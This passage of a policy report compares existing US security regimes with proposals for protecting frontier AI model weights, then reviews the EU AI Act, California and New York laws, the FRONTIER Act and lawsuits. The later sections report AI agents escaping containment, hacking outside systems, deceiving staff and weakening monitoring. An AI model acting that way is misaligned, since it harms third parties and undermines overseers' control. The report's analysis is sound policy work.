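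Letting every site write its own plan also took time. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that officials would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,100 plans. Officials later sped up the reviews, but by 2020 the Department of Homeland Security had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Some sites told auditors that the guidance no longer applied to them.

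The CFATS programme ended because Congress failed to renew it, although the chemical industry's main trade associations had asked for renewal. The House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate on 26 July 2023, as the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) recounts. The programme's legal authority expired two days later.

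CISA could no longer inspect sites or make them follow their plans, and offered voluntary help instead. After four months, Murray estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals and that hundreds of security gaps had gone unnoticed. These are projections from earlier rates, but CISA had certainly lost its up-to-date record of where the chemicals were.

### Firms that hold classified information

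A 1993 executive order created the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which covers private companies that hold government secrets. To join, a company needs a government agency or an existing contractor to sponsor it, and it has to deal with any foreign ownership or influence that might put the secrets at risk. It then follows detailed procedures that depend on whether the material is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and reports on its security to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency.

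The government can end a company's clearance, which stops its classified work, and an employee who deliberately mishandles secrets can go to prison. But a firm that does not depend on classified contracts can leave the programme if the rules become too burdensome.

Few public figures show how well the programme works. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the rules were easier to follow because they were unambiguous, but other interviewees found prescriptive rules too rigid for real workplaces. Small firms, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, say the cost is a serious barrier to entering federal work.

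NISP is aimed more directly at foreign intelligence services than the other regimes are, but it protects information that belongs to the government, so it would not normally cover a lab's own weights.

### Defence suppliers

Pentagon suppliers often hold sensitive but unclassified data. A contract clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) requires them to protect it on their own networks. For much of this data, they must meet 110 requirements from a NIST standard.

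At first the Pentagon let suppliers certify their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of them and found that they had not consistently implemented the required controls. Some had no second login check, and others handled known software flaws badly. "Everybody was falsely reporting a perfect score," Eric Rockwell, who runs an assessment company, told the trade magazine CRN (Alspach, 2026). Rockwell exaggerates, and he makes money from outside assessments, but the audit supports his main point.

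The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), announced in early 2020. In the first phase, suppliers still assessed themselves. In the second, due to start on 10 November 2026, many would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor to win contracts. The Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July 2026. An accompanying memo told officials to remove the certification terms from new tenders and, when the opportunity arose, from existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

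One reason was cost. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) says the programme drove innovative companies out of defence work. The other was a shortage of assessors, which the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, acknowledged in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Department of War, 2026). *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that there were only about 100 assessors in May, when experts thought the Pentagon needed thousands.

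Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026), a blog post by an IT services company, uses figures from the programme's accreditation body. If these figures are right, about 75,600 firms still needed certificates, or roughly 756 for each of 100 assessors. An assessor who finished one a week would have needed more than 14 years. The requirement would have entered contracts gradually, so not every firm needed its certificate on the first day, but a gradual start could not have made up for a shortage that large.

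Suppliers therefore assess themselves again, except where the government chooses to assess them. They still have to meet the 110 requirements. A firm that lies about its security faces penalties under the False Claims Act, as GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC* points out, but only if someone discovers the lie.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for industry comments, over half of them in favour of the pause. This is weak evidence about security, since many of those responding would save money. Davies made a better argument, that a certificate describes a company's security at one point in time and the programme needs to be more dynamic. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who helped to create CMMC, wrote in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026)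 that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems.

The suspension is not a strong argument against outside audits of AI labs, because there are few frontier developers and they can afford the fees. The shortage of assessors is more worrying. Far fewer people can judge whether a lab would withstand an intelligence service than can check a company against a list of 110 requirements.

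### The power grid

Utilities share electricity when demand is high, so a failure at one can black out its neighbours. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write voluntary standards. Some utilities did not fully follow them, and NERC asked for legal powers. After a larger blackout in 2003, Congress made the standards compulsory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

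Industry specialists still draft the standards, including the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for security. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve a draft, send it back or order NERC to deal with a particular problem, but cannot write the standard itself. Utilities that break an approved standard face fines. In 2019 NERC imposed a $10 million penalty for 127 security violations by companies it did not name.

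This arrangement uses industry expertise that a regulator may struggle to hire, but it also lets companies influence how strict the rules are. In 2019, GAO found that the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices that a leading standards body recommended.

The grid's reason for common rules applies to AI in a different form. Poor security at one lab doesn't directly weaken security at another, but several labs may have models of similar ability, and a thief who wants such a model can target the least secure lab. The country therefore gains less from the strongest lab's precautions than the lab spends on them.

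### Cloud services, payment cards, health records and pathogens

Cloud providers must get authorisation from FedRAMP to serve federal agencies, and those handling more sensitive data face stricter rules. Like CMMC, the programme had trouble keeping up with demand, and the delays led some agencies to use unauthorised services. A slow check can therefore reduce security if people bypass it.

Payment card companies created their own security standard after widespread fraud. It relies partly on automated scans of merchants' networks, but independent researchers found that some scanners missed known flaws, so insecure merchants could be certified. Health care has had too few investigators. The office that enforces the privacy law HIPAA had only 60 at one point, roughly one for every 17,000 of the more than a million organisations the law covers. When officials began proactive audits, they found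 widespread failures that self-assessments had missed.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. Pathogens resemble model weights more closely than uranium does, because a thief can grow a new stock from a tiny sample and leave the original vial apparently untouched. Security therefore depends heavily on controlling who can reach the vials, since counting them is not enough. Serious errors still happen. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that its laboratory at Dugway, Utah, had for about a decade been sending live anthrax to dozens of laboratories that expected dead samples.

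### Three ways to write a requirement

A prescriptive requirement specifies a measure, such as a particular kind of encryption, while an outcome-based requirement specifies a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A risk-informed requirement becomes stricter as the danger increases. NISP and the card standard are mostly prescriptive, and the nuclear rule is outcome-based. CFATS combined the risk-informed and outcome-based approaches by selecting sites according to risk and specifying the results they had to achieve.

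Mitch and colleagues illustrate the difference between prescriptive and outcome-based rules with a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A prescriptive rule might require a fence, which makes little sense around an open campus. An outcome-based rule would let the university lock and monitor just that building instead.

For an AI lab, a prescriptive rule might limit the data leaving its servers each year to 5 percent of the weights' size, as RAND suggests for SL4. An inspector could check this by measuring outgoing data. But if thieves learned to compress weights much further, a lab could obey the rule and still lose a usable model. An outcome-based rule might require the lab to stop a standard operation by a leading state service from stealing the weights. The lab would then have to tighten its limit as compression improved, without waiting for a new regulation. A risk-informed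 regime might apply either rule only to the most capable models.

Outcome-based rules take more work to supervise because inspectors must judge whether each plan is good enough, and two inspectors may disagree. Companies also need expertise to comply, and small health care providers struggled with the risk assessments that HIPAA requires. Prescriptive rules are quicker to apply, but they can become outdated and encourage companies to stop thinking about security once they have completed the list. Outcome-based rules can also become outdated if nobody updates the guidance that explains them, as happened with CFATS.

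Frontier developers have more security expertise than a rural clinic, and there are few enough of them for officials to study each plan closely, which favours outcome-based rules for the hardest problems. Prescriptive rules still make sense for the basics, where there is little reason to let each company invent its own approach. The 2019 audit of defence suppliers found failures in basic measures such as a second login check. Mitch and colleagues propose a similar mixture of rules for AI.

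An outcome-based rule works only if regulators can test whether the outcome has been achieved. Inspectors could check a chemical site's locks and cameras, but a lab has no similar way to show that a foreign intelligence service would fail to break in. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles this problem best, by sending a skilled team to attempt a break-in.

### Where the analogy breaks down

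Several of these regimes protect things whose theft is easier to detect than the theft of model weights. A fuel plant keeps a careful account of its uranium, so a theft should show up as a shortfall in its records. Copying model weights leaves the originals unchanged. Health and card data can also be copied, but criminals often expose the theft of card numbers by using them. If a foreign intelligence service ran a stolen model in its own data centre, the theft might never be discovered. Rules that depend on companies reporting thefts, or on the public shaming that follows, would therefore work less well for AI, and a government would have to rely more on testing defences before a theft occurred.

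AI also changes faster than any of these regimes. Outside certification under CMMC was due to start nearly seven years after the programme was announced. If algorithms kept improving at their past rate, the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance would fall to roughly a thousandth over such a period. In the three years between mock attacks, a reactor's layout changes little, while a lab may replace its best model several times and rebuild much of its software. AI labs would need checks triggered by events, such as the start of a major training run, as well as scheduled ones.

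The most important difference is the attacker. Most of these rules are meant to protect against terrorists, criminals or careless companies. Even for nuclear plants, NRC regulations do not require an operator to defend its reactor against attacks by foreign governments or other enemies of the United States, and that defence remains the government's job. Under an SL5 requirement, a private lab would have to defend itself against foreign states, which the country has never required of a nuclear plant. This strengthens the case for direct government help with those defences. NISP and DFARS are meant to keep information from foreign spies, but NISP has little public record and DFARS has a poor one.

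Hackers can also try again more easily than armed attackers. A team that fails to take a reactor will probably be killed or imprisoned, while a hacker working from abroad can return the next day. Suppose each attempt on a lab has a 6 percent chance of success, the failure rate in the 2025 nuclear exercises. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 12 times has about a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the lab would learn from the attempts it noticed, and the attacker would learn too. A pass rate that looks reassuring for armed raids would still be too low for network attacks.

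Because there are few frontier AI developers, a regulator with a modest staff could get to know each one well. But it would have little to compare, whereas the NRC can compare dozens of reactors to see which practices work. With so few companies, even an anonymous summary of failures might reveal which one it described.

### What carries over

The nuclear practice of defining an attacker and then imitating it in tests transfers best to AI, but the tests would have to be more frequent, and some should be unannounced, since a lab that knows the date can put its best staff on duty. The NRC's plan to let plants conduct their own exercises would be a poor precedent for AI. Companies could help plan a test, but a company that ran its own would have reason to avoid the weaknesses that would be most expensive to fix.

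The nuclear industry also has resident inspectors, who watch a plant's daily security. Watching every firm this closely would be far too expensive in most of these industries. In June 2023, CISA carried out 169 compliance inspections at chemical sites, a rate that would reach each of its 3,242 sites about once every 19 months. The same number of inspections would cover each of ten AI labs about four times a week. Labs would need longer inspections and more specialised inspectors, so this comparison overstates how often they could be inspected, but the number of firms would not be the obstacle it was for HIPAA or CMMC.

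Frontier AI developers would also need independent checks, because self-assessment hid basic failures in health care and defence. The government would have to train assessors and give them security clearances before any deadline took effect. Otherwise it would have to choose, as the Pentagon did in 2026, between shutting out companies that couldn't get an assessor and dropping the check. It could start with the few developers whose models are most worth stealing, then extend the checks to others as more assessors qualified.

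An expiry date in an AI law could end security requirements that still have broad support, even though it would also force Congress to reconsider old rules as the technology changes. The chemical programme, CFATS, lapsed because the Senate did not take up a bill before its summer recess, although the industry and all but one of the House members who voted supported the programme. Congress could instead require a review of the AI rules every two years and keep the duties in force until it voted to change them.

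## What existing laws require

No US federal statute sets a security standard for frontier developers as a group. The rules for defence contractors and nuclear plants apply only to companies that do that work, and Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary scheme. The binding rules come from the European Union and a few US states, and the oldest took effect in August 2025. The EU requires security adequate for the model, while California and New York mostly require a large developer to publish a security policy and follow it.

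### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, a category that covers most frontier models. These developers must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Article 55 duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

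The Act does not define "adequate". Its preamble mentions leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The word "algorithms" could cover some of a lab's algorithmic insights, which the state laws leave out. However, a preamble can only help courts interpret a duty and cannot create one.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts at the Commission's invitation and published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary. Under the safety and security chapter, each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final text dropped that reference, but the attackers it names are roughly the ones SL3 addresses.

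The goal has to include foreign intelligence services only if they are "expected". In 2025, a developer could perhaps have said that it did not expect them, but that became much harder after the NSA warned in December 2026 that foreign spies were targeting AI companies. Even then, a signatory could expect a state to attack and still aim to stop only its smaller operations, because the Code does not say how large an operation the defences must withstand.

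The Code's measures resemble RAND's middle levels. A signatory keeps a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypts the weights, and limits who and what can access them. It runs background checks on people who could get access, looks for signs of tampering in training data, and confines its models so that they cannot copy themselves elsewhere. It also has outsiders review and attack its defences. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

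These commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But if Chinese models are about 90 days behind, as the estimates suggest, and the best of them are downloadable, the commitments could lapse for a particular model within months of its release, even though the methods used to develop it might still be worth stealing.

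Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but does not by itself prove compliance. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. A company that does not sign has to show by other adequate means that it meets the duties, and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

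The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before ordering a company to fix weak security, the Commission may first have to evaluate the model. This is because the Act's general power to order compliance lists two other articles but not the one containing the cybersecurity duty. The Commission can separately demand measures against a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It can fine a company for inadequate security without such an evaluation.

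### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The law does not specify how strong that protection must be, and it does not mention training methods or other research secrets.

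Because the law holds each lab to the promises in its own security framework, a cautious lawyer would advise labs to promise less. Suppose one lab promises encryption, two-step login and a yearly review of who has access. It does all of this, and a criminal gang still steals its best model. A second lab promises most of RAND's SL4 measures, including a 24-hour wait before any change to access controls, and an engineer skips the wait to repair a fault. Only the second lab has broken the law, although it is far more secure.

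A lab can also weaken its promises later. It has to publish the new framework within 30 days and give a reason for any material change, but nobody has to approve the change. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, a statement by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, says all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years.

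SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, including its security measures, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework or report an incident.

The incident-reporting rule has a large gap for stolen model weights. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft, even if it found out the same day. If the stolen model later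 helped someone hurt people, the developer might never learn of the connection.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who tell the authorities or their managers about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes many security engineers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. A weak published plan is not itself a violation, so an engineer who reports one is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the weakness creates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

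California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers to have "reasonable" protections suited to the model's risks, including the risk from sophisticated attackers. A court could have found a developer's security unreasonable even if the developer had followed its own policy.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version required "reasonable" protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors, and banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amendments replaced most of the text with wording close to California's.

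The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their unreleased weights. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed. The act has no whistleblower rules, as CSIS points out, but New York's general labour law protects employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct.

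New York went further than California in one respect, by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and make rules. That office could ask for more detail about security than California does. Its authority to set a minimum level of protection is less certain, because the amendments removed much of the language that would have supported it.

Illinois has since passed a third state law, SB 315, which requires evaluation by an outside party. California and New York considered the same requirement and dropped it. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have passed. If so, such modest laws mainly keep developers from abandoning their current practices. That has some value, but it is unlikely to move a company from SL2 to SL4.

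### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It came out of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

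Much of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives follows SB 53, but it defines a critical safety incident more widely. The definition has four parts:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

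The first and third parts omit California's condition that someone die or be injured. The bill's 72-hour reporting deadline would therefore cover a theft in which no one was hurt. It would also cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 if the escape of OpenAI's agents counted as a loss of control, a term the bill does not define.

The bill's security duty, to publish and follow a framework that covers nonpublic weights, closely resembles California's. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue regulations with minimum requirements for these frameworks, and would have to review them at least once a year. The bill requires the regulations to cover cybersecurity but leaves their strictness to the Under Secretary, who could require defences against state attackers or only a paragraph on encryption.

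The bill may also have a drafting flaw. The penalties, up to $1 million a day, apply to violations of its section on transparency. That section lists the subjects a framework must cover but does not require the framework to meet the Under Secretary's regulations. A developer with a substandard plan could argue that it had broken no rule that carries a penalty. A court would probably read the sections together, and Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

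A licensed outside organisation would also assess, at least every six months, whether a very large developer's framework and practices reduced catastrophic risk enough. The bill defines this as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh that risk. An unfavourable assessment would not in itself be a violation, but the company would have to explain within 14 days how it was implementing the recommended fixes. The Under Secretary could also specify by regulation when corrective action is compulsory.

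A bipartisan federal bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could also let work continue on condition that the developer adopted specified security measures. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. CSIS had found that legal powers to shut a model down had lost support among state lawmakers by June, but the federal bill included such a power a month later.

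The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, Anthropic could have challenged the June 2026 letter that led it to take two models offline, if the Commerce Department had cited such a risk. The department could probably avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping controlled technology from foreign nationals.

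### The effect on state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning public disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. This would cover the published frameworks and incident reports at the centre of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The word "new" could be read to exempt existing laws, but the bill bars states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, which suggests that its drafters meant to displace both acts.

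The three areas do not include security. A state law that required a developer to keep its weights in an isolated network, but required no disclosure, audit or report, might remain valid, though it would be hard to enforce without any of these. The bill also leaves in place general laws that do not target AI developers, such as nuisance and fraud laws, and lets state attorneys general who opt in sue under the federal act.

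The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal at the start of November, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also describes a rival draft that Anthropic circulated in October, which would override SB 53 and let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only in extreme cases. AI safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would revise the part on state law and reconsider the risk thresholds.

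Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think that voters gave Congress a mandate to deal with AI, but that it is unclear what form its efforts will take. Trahan's support gives the bill some chance of being revived under a Democratic majority, which may be less willing to override state laws.

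### Whether a weak plan is enough

The laws differ most clearly in how they would treat a developer that publishes a weak security plan and follows it faithfully.

| Law | Status | Would this developer be in breach? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Probably | Security must be "adequate", whatever the plan promises |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | The law sets no minimum level of security |
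| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Probably not | Close to California's law, though a state office can make rules |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, not law | Depends on the regulations | Commerce would set minimum requirements for plans |

ARI goes further and says that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is a fair description of the security rules in the state laws. But it leaves out the EU's duty, which uses the word "adequate", and it is slightly unfair to the FRONTIER Act, which would at least have someone judge adequacy. Still, no court has yet interpreted the EU's duty, and if the Commission accepts whatever goal a signatory sets for itself, the EU's requirement could differ little from California's in practice.

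California's approach is defensible because state officials know less about securing model weights than the labs do, and a detailed standard written in 2025 would already look dated. Once companies have published their plans, customers and journalists can compare them, and the attorney general can enforce the promises they contain.

Public comparison works worst for security, because a detailed plan would help attackers. SB 53 therefore allows developers to redact anything that would compromise their cybersecurity, but the general statement left for readers could describe either a strong defence or a poor one. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so a company could keep its plan secret from the public but would still have to satisfy an official who had read it. This seems a better arrangement for security than publication alone.

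### California's suit against OpenAI

The first large state case over a frontier developer's security practices relies on much older law. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. He argues that OpenAI put infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and so became a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also says the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

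The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It alleges that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). If the state can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to present the July attack as a freak accident. The company replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

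Public nuisance covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. California courts have interpreted it broadly before. In 2017 an appeal court upheld liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, which may explain why the complaint stresses what OpenAI knew. But in 2021 a trial judge rejected a nuisance case against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmred particular organisations and that a risk to everyone else does not yet count as interference.

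SB 53 alone would have given the state less power to act. The July attack caused no reported death or injury, so it would not have counted as a critical safety incident through loss of control. In October, OpenAI disclosed behavior that is more likely to qualify, in which agents working on internal coding tasks had tried to deceive staff and weaken monitoring. SB 53 covers such deception even without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The act's penalties are also small for a company of OpenAI's size.

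A victory for California could support a duty to protect model weights from theft, but would not directly establish one, because the case concerns what a model did to other people's systems. If a developer can create a public nuisance by knowingly running dangerous agents behind weak barriers, it could arguably also create one by knowingly storing a dangerous model with weak security.

Other US authorities are using general laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents and their safeguards, according to Lau and colleagues' October roundup. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Authorities can use these cases to punish a company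 for misleading people or causing harm, but only after the event, and the cases give other developers little guidance on how much security is enough.

### The EU investigations and the research exemption

The Commission may soon test its powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

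The exemption covers research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, which seems to include an internal hacking test of an unreleased model. The same provision does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and agents that break into another organisation's servers are plainly acting in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside a laboratory or simulation, and the companies had meant their agents to stay inside one.

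The Commission has a better argument about any model that was already on sale in Europe when the test took place, because the exemption applies only before a model reaches the market. For a model that went on sale afterwards, the Commission can cite its own guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with pre-training. The companies could answer that guidelines cannot override the text of the Act.

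The Commission may in any case have better grounds under the duties to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents than under the cybersecurity duty. The cybersecurity duty is mainly about protecting a model from theft and tampering, whereas these agents attacked outsiders. The scope of the research exemption still matters a great deal for theft, because a broad exemption would prevent the EU from requiring any protection for a finished model until its release.

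## National security agencies as overseers

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act give oversight of frontier developers to civilian officials. The White House has relied instead on agencies that deal with foreign spies and hackers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, assigned the director of the NSA to judge which AI models are dangerously good at hacking. The order lets these agencies examine a model before release. They know a great deal about preventing theft, but the order doesn't require the developer to protect the model from it.

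### What security agencies can offer

A lab's security team learns about attackers mainly from the attacks it detects on its own network. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it might discover that an intelligence service is targeting a lab's supplier before the lab notices. The FBI investigates espionage inside the United States and, unlike a company, can obtain search warrants and make arrests. CISA collects less intelligence of its own, but as a civilian agency it can openly share warnings and technical advice with many companies.

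The agencies can also combine what several companies observe, as they did in the September advisory on distillation. But the advisory gives a puzzling date for GPT-5, which suggests that official accounts can contain mistakes, and a company that receives only a summary may be unable to find them.

Security agencies can imitate a state attack more convincingly than most commercial testers. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, and the Pentagon has teams that attack its own networks as a foreign state would. They probably know methods that are not public. But using such a method in a test would reveal it to the lab's engineers. An agency might therefore save its best methods for real targets, and the lab could pass a test that was easier than a real attack.

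The Defense and Energy Departments also have guarded buildings, isolated networks and cleared staff, which a developer would need years to assemble. A developer could use these facilities to test a model for knowledge of weapons, or to store a copy of an unreleased model. They would be less useful for a model with millions of customers, which has to run on large numbers of commercial chips.

Some of this help is already government policy. NSPM-11, the June memorandum that mentions help with vetting, also covers the security of data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this could include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical support. The NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for the agency's part of the work.

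None of this help requires the power to regulate. That power could make the help less effective, because a lab might hide a weakness from an agency that could delay its next product. But an agency that can only offer help can do nothing about a careless lab that refuses the help.

### The executive order step by step

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company delayed the model's release and gave about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence a preview, so that they could repair the flaws first. The order creates a government scheme to give defenders this kind of head start.

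The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the scheme. They had to develop a classified benchmark to test how well a model can hack, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

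The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers that lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, which get the model early, particularly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

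Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 May and to the public on 1 June. The government's access could start on 1 April. The order doesn't say how long the partners should have the model to themselves, so the developer could instead release it to the public on 2 May.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says this confirms the administration's commitment to a voluntary approach.

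| Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? | What the order makes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the benchmark and threshold | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | No | Nothing, because the process is classified |
| Designate a covered model | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | No | No list of models or public definition |
| Give the government access | The developer | Yes | The 30-day limit |
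| Choose trusted partners | The developer and the government | Yes | No criteria |

"You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). He reads the order correctly, but his point probably matters more after a model's release than before it, because the NSA can't easily test a model that its developer keeps to itself. Once the model is released, the agency can test it like any other customer.

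An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Trump rejected that draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the shorter period would let labs comply without delaying new models. That may be true if the government's tests run alongside the developer's own. But the Congressional Research Service warns the review could be too short to identify a model's risks.

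### No duty to protect the weights

The order's opening section makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of its instructions cover how a developer should secure its model weights or research. A lab could submit a model with the highest hacking score the NSA had ever recorded, keep the weights on a poorly guarded server and still comply with the order.

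The closest the order comes to a security requirement is that the government's own access to models must be subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The order doesn't specify whether access means having a copy of the weights or only being able to query the model. A copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights from, and the Congressional Research Service notes that holding sensitive details about models would make federal systems a target.

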